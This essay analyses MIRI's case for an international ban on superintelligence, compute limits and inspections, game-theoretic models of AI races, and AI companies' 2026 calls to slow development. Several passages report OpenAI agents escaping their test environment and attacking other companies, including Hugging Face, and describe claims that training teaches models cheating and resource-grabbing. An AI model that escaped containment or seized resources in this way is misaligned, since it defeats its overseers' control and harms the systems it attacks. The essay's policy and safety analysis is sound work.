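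Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce a limit like this. The draft would require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so 16 of them would need about two years of continuous running to perform 10^24 operations, and in practice much longer. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in under three hours. The rule therefore exempts small users, who couldn't do much damage in secret.

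In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares said that training a frontier AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and that the United States and China should treat these chips like uranium, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries alone would be enough to keep any company or third country from reaching superintelligence by itself.

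A limit on computation gets weaker as programmers find methods that need less of it. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, after ten years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 10^27 today. The draft therefore also bans some research, including work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

This is by far the most intrusive part of the proposal and probably the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but a researcher can keep an idea for a better algorithm in their head. The draft relies on national laws backed by several overlapping ways of checking on researchers. That might work well for the few thousand people who know how to build the best systems, since most of them are easy to find, but it would work less well for someone unknown.

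If a country refused to join, or cheated, the others would start with measures such as sanctions. Force would be the last resort, as in Yudkowsky's article. There would be no world government to enforce the agreement, so enforcement would depend on whether the strongest members were prepared to act.

### Which part of the old argument did they give up?

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that somebody would eventually create a superintelligence, whatever the safeguards. Soares took a different view in an October 2026 interview, reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 50% and had stopped paying into his pension, but he added, "I don't think it's inevitable." He also told Exame that his book's title begins with "if".

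The change is smaller than it looks, because MIRI has given up only the claim that no safeguard could hold for long enough to matter. It still believes that companies will build a superintelligence if nobody stops them. It has never claimed that a ban could last for a thousand years, and it doesn't want one to. MIRI wrote in a footnote to its communications strategy that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human machines.

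MIRI has also changed its mind about what the extra time is for. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought delay would gain nothing and leave a later generation facing the same choice. According to the January 2024 update, he and Soares now think people shouldn't attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They would rather have scientists make people smarter, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people. A commenter had suggested much the same to Yudkowsky in 2008. Bourgon noted that others at MIRI varied in how much hope they had for this plan.

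AI's hardware requirements also make their new position much stronger, although this wasn't one of the two reasons they gave. In 2001 Yudkowsky worried about a lone hacker in a basement, whom no treaty could have stopped. The AI that companies went on to build needs enormous data centres full of specialised chips. As long as that remains true, prevention is much more practical than he had expected.

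### The campaign in 2026

MIRI had trouble raising money for the new strategy at first. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, had a target of $6 million and raised $3.4 million, nearly half of it from a matching grant. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. The fundraiser's larger donors included an Edwin Evans, which is also the name of the man whose 1999 suggestion to outlaw assemblers provoked Yudkowsky into thinking up Nonsuppression.

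Some of the money pays for ordinary publicity. In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction risk, in the hope that readers interested in the other topics will also read about extinction. The same newsletter reported an article in The Hill that urged the American government to organise a global halt. At the end of a public debate with Soares on the panel, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson backed a treaty to ban superintelligence.

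In 2024 MIRI said that it wouldn't invest in protests, because they didn't suit its strengths. It has since started collecting names for a march on Washington. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 443* describes the scheme as an assurance contract, in which nobody has to turn up until 100,000 people have signed. This is a sensible way to avoid a small march, and it fits MIRI's message that people should stop if others will stop too.

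Events then helped the campaign. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked other companies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted these incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, on the anniversary of the book. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and within days several heads of AI companies also called for slower progress. MIRI responded with a post, "Meeting the moment", and a statement by Aaron Scher of its governance team, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese officials' remarks in favour of international cooperation on AI.

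Other groups were asking for much the same thing by then. ControlAI, a nonprofit run by Andrea Miotti, had been showing American congressional offices a draft bill to prohibit superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reported that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and seek an international agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced similar legislation.

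### What the critics say now

Many of MIRI's opponents don't believe in the danger, so they don't argue about treaties. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and would lose more than most from a limit on chips, puts the chance of AI ending humanity at zero. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a long reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. Their main complaint is that no observation could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's story wrong before it was too late to matter.

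This criticism has some merit. Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, so years of good behaviour wouldn't reassure him. But he also says that training a machine on hundreds of millions of hard problems teaches it any habit that helps solve them, including cheating and grabbing resources. That prediction about present-day machines could have turned out wrong, but the incidents of 2026 support it. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence with such habits would kill everyone, a claim nobody can test safely.

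When people ask for a more exact probability, Soares compares humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff. A tree might catch the bus on the way down, but it makes sense to stop first and discuss the odds afterwards. But humanity would give up more by stopping than the passengers would, because it would lose whatever the next generation of AI could have done for medicine and everything else. Soares wants researchers to keep working on specialised systems for things like cancer and safer cars, which would preserve some of those benefits but surely not all.

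The objection from national rivalry has more powerful supporters. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes President Trump's response to a reporter who asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins." MIRI replies that nobody wins, because a superintelligence that its makers can't control is as deadly to them as to their rivals. If both governments believed this, neither would have much reason to cheat on a halt. If only one did, it would have to rely on inspections, and the memo of friendly Chinese statements would offer very little assurance.

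Critics have also said that enforcing a halt could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes alarmed many readers of TIME, and some took it as a call for violence. He replied that he meant lawful force by governments under a treaty publicly known in advance, and that a clearer threat would make the use of force less likely. Deterrence has often worked this way, but it can fail, particularly if a government doubts that its enemies would risk nuclear war over a data center.

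The alternative to a treaty may be no more peaceful. In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the effort, perhaps by attacking its data centres. Under a treaty, every country would at least know beforehand what counted as grounds for an attack.

One of the first readers of the January 2024 update had a different complaint, that MIRI would probably fail at politics and only discourage people from doing technical research. The institute still funds a little alignment work of its own. But it now says on its "About" page that its past efforts failed and that the problem isn't on track to be solved in time, and a talented student who believed that might well decide to work on something else.

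## If superintelligence is coming anyway, does it follow that one should build it first?

Even if somebody is going to build a superintelligence whatever you do, that doesn't by itself mean you should try to build it first. Staying out won't prevent it, but joining in can help only if you have a real chance of finishing first, have a better chance than your rivals of making the machine safe, and don't make those rivals more reckless by joining.

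### What joining changes

Suppose other groups are certain to build a superintelligence, and theirs would have a 10% chance of being safe. Yours would have a 50% chance of being safe, and you would have a 10% chance of building one first. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

If you stay out, the chance of a good outcome is 10%. If you enter with a 10% chance of winning, and a win by you has a 50% chance of turning out well, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14%. The gain of four points is your chance of winning multiplied by the 40-point difference between your odds of a good outcome and your rivals'. However sincerely a group cared about safety, with only a 1% chance of winning it would add 0.4 points.

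The gain is also easy to lose:

| Effect of your entry | Good outcome if you stay out | Good outcome if you enter |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before | 10% | 14% |
| Rivals hurry, and their safety halves to 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Rivals carry on as before, but the chance that anyone builds rises from 80% to 90% | 28% | 22.6% |

When the rivals hurry, the sum becomes 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05. Entering helps only if their safety stays above about 5.6%.

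In the last row, a world where nobody builds a superintelligence counts as a good outcome. If you stay out, there is a 20% chance that nobody builds one and an 80% chance that somebody does, with a one in ten chance that it is safe. The total chance of a good outcome is therefore 28%. If you enter, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 23%. Entering would do more good than harm only if it raised the chance of anyone building one by less than about 3.7 percentage points.

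This is why it matters so much whether superintelligence is certain or only very likely. If it is certain, no project can make it more likely, so someone who believes it is inevitable can ignore the last row. Everyone else has to count the risk that their own project will create a superintelligence that would otherwise never have been built.

The argument works much better for a strong contender. If you had a 50% chance of winning, entering the race would raise the chance of a good outcome to at least 25%, even if it made every rival's machine certain to fail. A leading company might therefore have a good case for building superintelligence, even though a charity with one researcher had a very poor one.

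But trying harder to win may make you less safe. Suppose hurrying doubled your chance of winning to 20% but cut your chance of being safe from 50% to 30%. The chance of a good outcome would still be 14% (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1), and your rivals would have a faster competitor to worry about.

### When every team cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between speed and safety mathematically. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it, but Carl Shulman worked on it while a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI. One of the best-known arguments against racing therefore came partly from the organisation that had once planned to build Friendly AI first.

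In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

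Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The easiest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
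- If it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance *ε* of causing a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when these are equal, which gives a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that is more than 1, they take every precaution. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50%, and five choose 20%.

More ability helps, because when *µ* is high a team can't gain much by skimping. Less enmity helps too. The number of teams and what they know about each other have more complicated effects. Putting *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

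| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. But when each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can make disaster less likely. Only the weak teams then take big risks, and if ability matters enough, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. With *µ* = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

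The researchers were surprised to find that ignorance is safest, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead, its safety level is 0.8. A capable newcomer that then arrives only 0.3 behind makes the world much more dangerous without building anything, because the leader's safety level drops to 0.3.

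The newcomer's good intentions don't help, because every team in the model already considers a disaster the worst outcome. The teams take risks because they mind losing. A team with no enmity would take full precautions and accept the result. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky asked for something similar when he told supporters to let a fellow Singularitarian build the AI. But his request did little to reduce the danger from people who wanted to win and had never read his principles.

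The model leaves out a safety-minded developer's main claim, that it can make an AI safer than its rivals could *at the same speed*. It assumes that every team faces the same tradeoff between safety and speed. So the model can't be used to decide whether a particular company should join, and its percentages aren't forecasts. But it does show that the harm done to rivals could easily be large, and the founding argument left out that harm.

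### Does a worse disaster make people stop?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds a range of conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", in which rational competitors deploy an AI despite expecting a loss. This region gets wider as the possible catastrophe gets worse, so greater danger does not necessarily end the race.

His full model follows how the value of AI changes over time, but a simple version shows the main idea. The winner gets a prize *V* and the loser gets nothing. Whoever deploys an AI has a probability *q* of causing a disaster in which each side loses *D*. If your rival is about to deploy, going first is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* to you, and waiting is worth −*qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)*V*, and *D* cancels out because you face the same risk of disaster either way.

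If your rival would wait as long as you did, though, waiting is worth 0 and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan's result therefore depends on the other side going ahead anyway. He contrasts his work with a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins. They found that both sides can hold back if the harm from an uncontrolled AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

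Newer research is mixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain, while Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest. The findings probably differ because firms that have agreed to slow down need to see whether anyone is cheating, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' older model make no agreements.

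*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about how real people behave. Players chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The stakes in a game are far lower than those for a company with billions of dollars at risk. But if the result carries over, a careful developer that takes the lead may make everybody behind it less careful.

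### The most optimistic group goes first

A group also has to judge whether it is safer than its rivals, and the groups that decide to build will tend to be those that overestimate their own safety. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes the general problem. Several people can each do something that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the thing will happen more often than it should, because only one person has to overestimate the benefits.

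Suppose releasing some new technology would be harmful, and each of five well-meaning groups has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding it would be good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Yudkowsky's "But someone will" rule relies on the same arithmetic. He used it to predict what other people would do, but it gives you just as much reason to wonder whether you are the one making the mistake.

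*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much.

The same thing can happen when groups decide whether to enter a race. Suppose ten groups would each be no safer than the existing builders, but each has a one-in-ten chance of mistakenly thinking it would be five times safer. There is then a 65% chance that at least one joins for this reason. Its entry will not improve the chance of a good outcome, and it may make everyone else hurry.

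*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) recommends discouraging people from acting alone when others in the same position have decided not to. On this advice, someone who wanted to build a superintelligence for humanity's sake would first ask why others with the same aim were holding back.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the curse is about mistakes made by people who care about safety, so it doesn't cover those who dismiss it, and asking them for more modesty won't stop them.

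Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, points out that those who proposed the principle of conformity concede that history doesn't support it. People who acted without waiting for society's consent have often been right. In 2000, a strict conformist would have noticed that almost nobody in AI research was worried about superintelligence, and might have kept quiet about it.

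Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If any of five groups can veto something good, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly doing so, they will block it 67% of the time. For most technologies that is a serious mistake, but for a machine that nobody can switch off again, wrongly blocking it is much better than wrongly building it.

### Improving the odds without winning

A group that cares about the outcome can try to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of building superintelligence itself. Bostrom called this differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's "selective support" of 2001 was the same idea without the slowing down.

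In the earlier example, entering the race raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 14%. If the same group instead published a method that raised everybody's safety from 10% to 15%, it would do more good than by entering, and it wouldn't need to win the race.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions a long argument over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counted as safety research. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the developers train it to give answers people prefer. This makes the model better behaved and much easier to sell. Anthropic thinks RLHF was safety research and says it laid the foundation for later methods. Both sides have a point, because the same technique can make each model safer and speed up the development of the next, more dangerous one.

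The distinction also does no good unless other developers adopt the safer method. They are more likely to adopt it if they have to give up little, and a company in a race may ignore a method that slows it down.

Anthropic said in 2023 that one of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate" safety work. But it thought researchers had to do much of this work on the most powerful models, which someone has to build first. If that is right, safety researchers can't simply stay out of the race and advise whoever wins.

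### OpenAI: somebody other than Google

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, made the same argument in 2015 that Yudkowsky had made in 2000. On 25 May, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to the court records published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

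In two sentences, Altman goes from saying AI is inevitable to proposing to build it. He has some idea of what would make his project better than Google's, since he wants a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and promises to support regulation. But he doesn't ask how Google might respond to a new competitor. By 24 June, he was describing the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to give power to individuals.

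That summer, Altman was also planning a public letter about regulating AI. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. Waiting was probably good tactics, because people take the head of an AI laboratory more seriously than an investor, but it also meant that they would start building AI before calling for regulation.

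OpenAI's leaders soon had trouble deciding which of them could safely control AGI. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about plans for a new company. They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear but thought the proposed structure could give Musk the same power. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

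People can easily agree that someone better than Google should build superintelligence and still disagree about who that should be. OpenAI had only a handful of leaders, and they disagreed about it within two years.

### What came from the institute, and what only looks like it

The email closely resembles the founding argument of 2000, but that doesn't prove that Altman got it from there. Oppenheimer's colleagues had the same thought, "If we don't, someone worse will," long before the Extropian list existed.

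Some evidence suggests that Bostrom and Yudkowsky influenced Musk and Altman. One reader of the LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman* commented that both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him by the end of 2015. That would connect them to ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed over many years, but it is only a reader's claim. Altman himself went further in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He wrote this nearly eight years later, and was plainly enjoying the joke that Yudkowsky had sped up the thing he feared. Still, a founder's account of why his company exists is much better evidence of influence than a similarity between two texts.

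In the same message, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody took general AI seriously. Peter Thiel, who gave money to the institute, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, already knew Yudkowsky's arguments but was critical of them. The institute's circle helped DeepMind get started, but that doesn't show it persuaded the founders that they had to build a superintelligence before someone worse did.

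Dario Amodei also had direct contact with the institute before he co-founded Anthropic. But he mostly argued against Yudkowsky in the 2013 conversation about its strategy, so if the conversation influenced Anthropic's plan, it may have been mainly by helping him work out what he didn't believe.

### Anthropic's reasons for building

Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before they left to start their own company. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers needed the largest models:

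- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody needs large models to prove it.

This is a better argument than Altman's, because it only requires Anthropic to stay close enough to the front to study dangerous systems and share what it learns, not to finish first. The company also acknowledged that safety research might speed up dangerous technology, and called the choice a difficult trade-off. It said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it straight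 away.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that nobody can make a very advanced AI safe. In that case, it would collect the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could prevent anyone from building one. This plan gives Anthropic a way out that the institute's founders didn't have in 2000, but it relies on the company recognising that its own product can't be made safe after spending enormous sums on it.

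In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes, Matuschak complains that the statement doesn't discuss how Anthropic will affect other laboratories or why they would pay attention to its safety work. He also finds nothing about the incentives of its founders, investors and staff, all of whom he expects to face pressure to speed up. These are good objections, because in the worked example, whether joining helps depends on its effect on rivals.

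A later text comes closer to the founding argument. kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes a passage presented as Anthropic's own that describes the company's existence as a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", careful developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. The passage openly states the inevitability premise and claims that Anthropic is safer than the alternative.

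Whenever someone starts a laboratory because they believe superintelligence is coming anyway, they make that belief truer and the argument a little easier for the next founder to make. Altman could point to Google, Anthropic's founders could point to Google and OpenAI, and anyone starting today can point to all three.

### The companies ask for a slower race

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking their government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

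Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer had shown how badly a group of capable systems could behave. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

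Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

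In 2001, Yudkowsky thought waiting would make an AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. Amodei, by contrast, thinks time is useful, but only when researchers have the right machines to study. He may be right, but this is also a very convenient belief for someone who spent the years before 2026 building those machines.

Other companies responded quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the same question for weeks. OpenAI also promised to accept outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Musk supported Amodei too, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back would protect people from misuse of a released model, but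 it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since the agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also lists Hassabis as a supporter, so the heads of four leading laboratories had all accepted the principle. The governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and keep control of the technology in Washington.

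This episode partly tests Tan's prediction that "warning shots", or disasters too small to end the world, won't slow an AI race. One such warning led OpenAI to pause some of its training and several rivals to endorse a slowdown, but the pause lasted weeks and the race continued.

### Must careful developers stay at the front?

The people running these companies may all sincerely want to go slower, yet each may refuse to be the first to slow down. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win its customers, investors and researchers. She also notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A careless rival could then make OpenAI less careful, much as in the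 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

They suggested that teams could escape by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing to take more precautions than they would choose alone. Amodei's plan attempts such an agreement. The evaluators matter because nobody will keep to it without some way of checking on the others. But they could cause the problem in the table above if they told everyone exactly how close the competition was. It would be safest for them to report whether a company is keeping its promises, but not how powerful its next model is.

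In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei tried to separate Anthropic's strategy from the argument for building first. He wrote that its "Race to the Top" was meant to show that responsible practices were possible and make other companies want to copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. For example, when a new employee tells him they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

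This directly answers the worry about rivals. In the example at the start, your entry might *raise* their safety. If that safety went from 10% to 15%, the chance of a good outcome would be 18.5% instead of 14%. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In his examples, companies copy things that attract recruits and some safety practices, which are much easier to copy than a decision to give up a lead.

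In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic is pulling others into both a race towards better safety and a race towards superintelligence. He doesn't think that is a good trade if even the best safety practices aren't good enough. He also points out that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. That weakens the case for staying in the lead, but not the case for having powerful models to study.

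Amodei has rejected the build-first argument for rival companies but still accepts it for rival countries. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states mustn't build AI first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it fails there too. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else, and think a race would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, while giving safety research less chance to work. International cooperation, perhaps with some careful deterrence, might bring most of the same benefits with much less danger. The disagreement is partly about how bad it would be for a rival to win. A government that regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction will accept almost any risk to prevent one, and the Chinese government can reason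 the same way about its rivals.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei also proposed laws requiring independent testing, with the power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Such a delay sets a company back in a race, and the founding argument alone gives no reason to accept it.

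Critics doubted it was enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods were too short to stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but objected that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested that somebody write the strong law described in Amodei's essay and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
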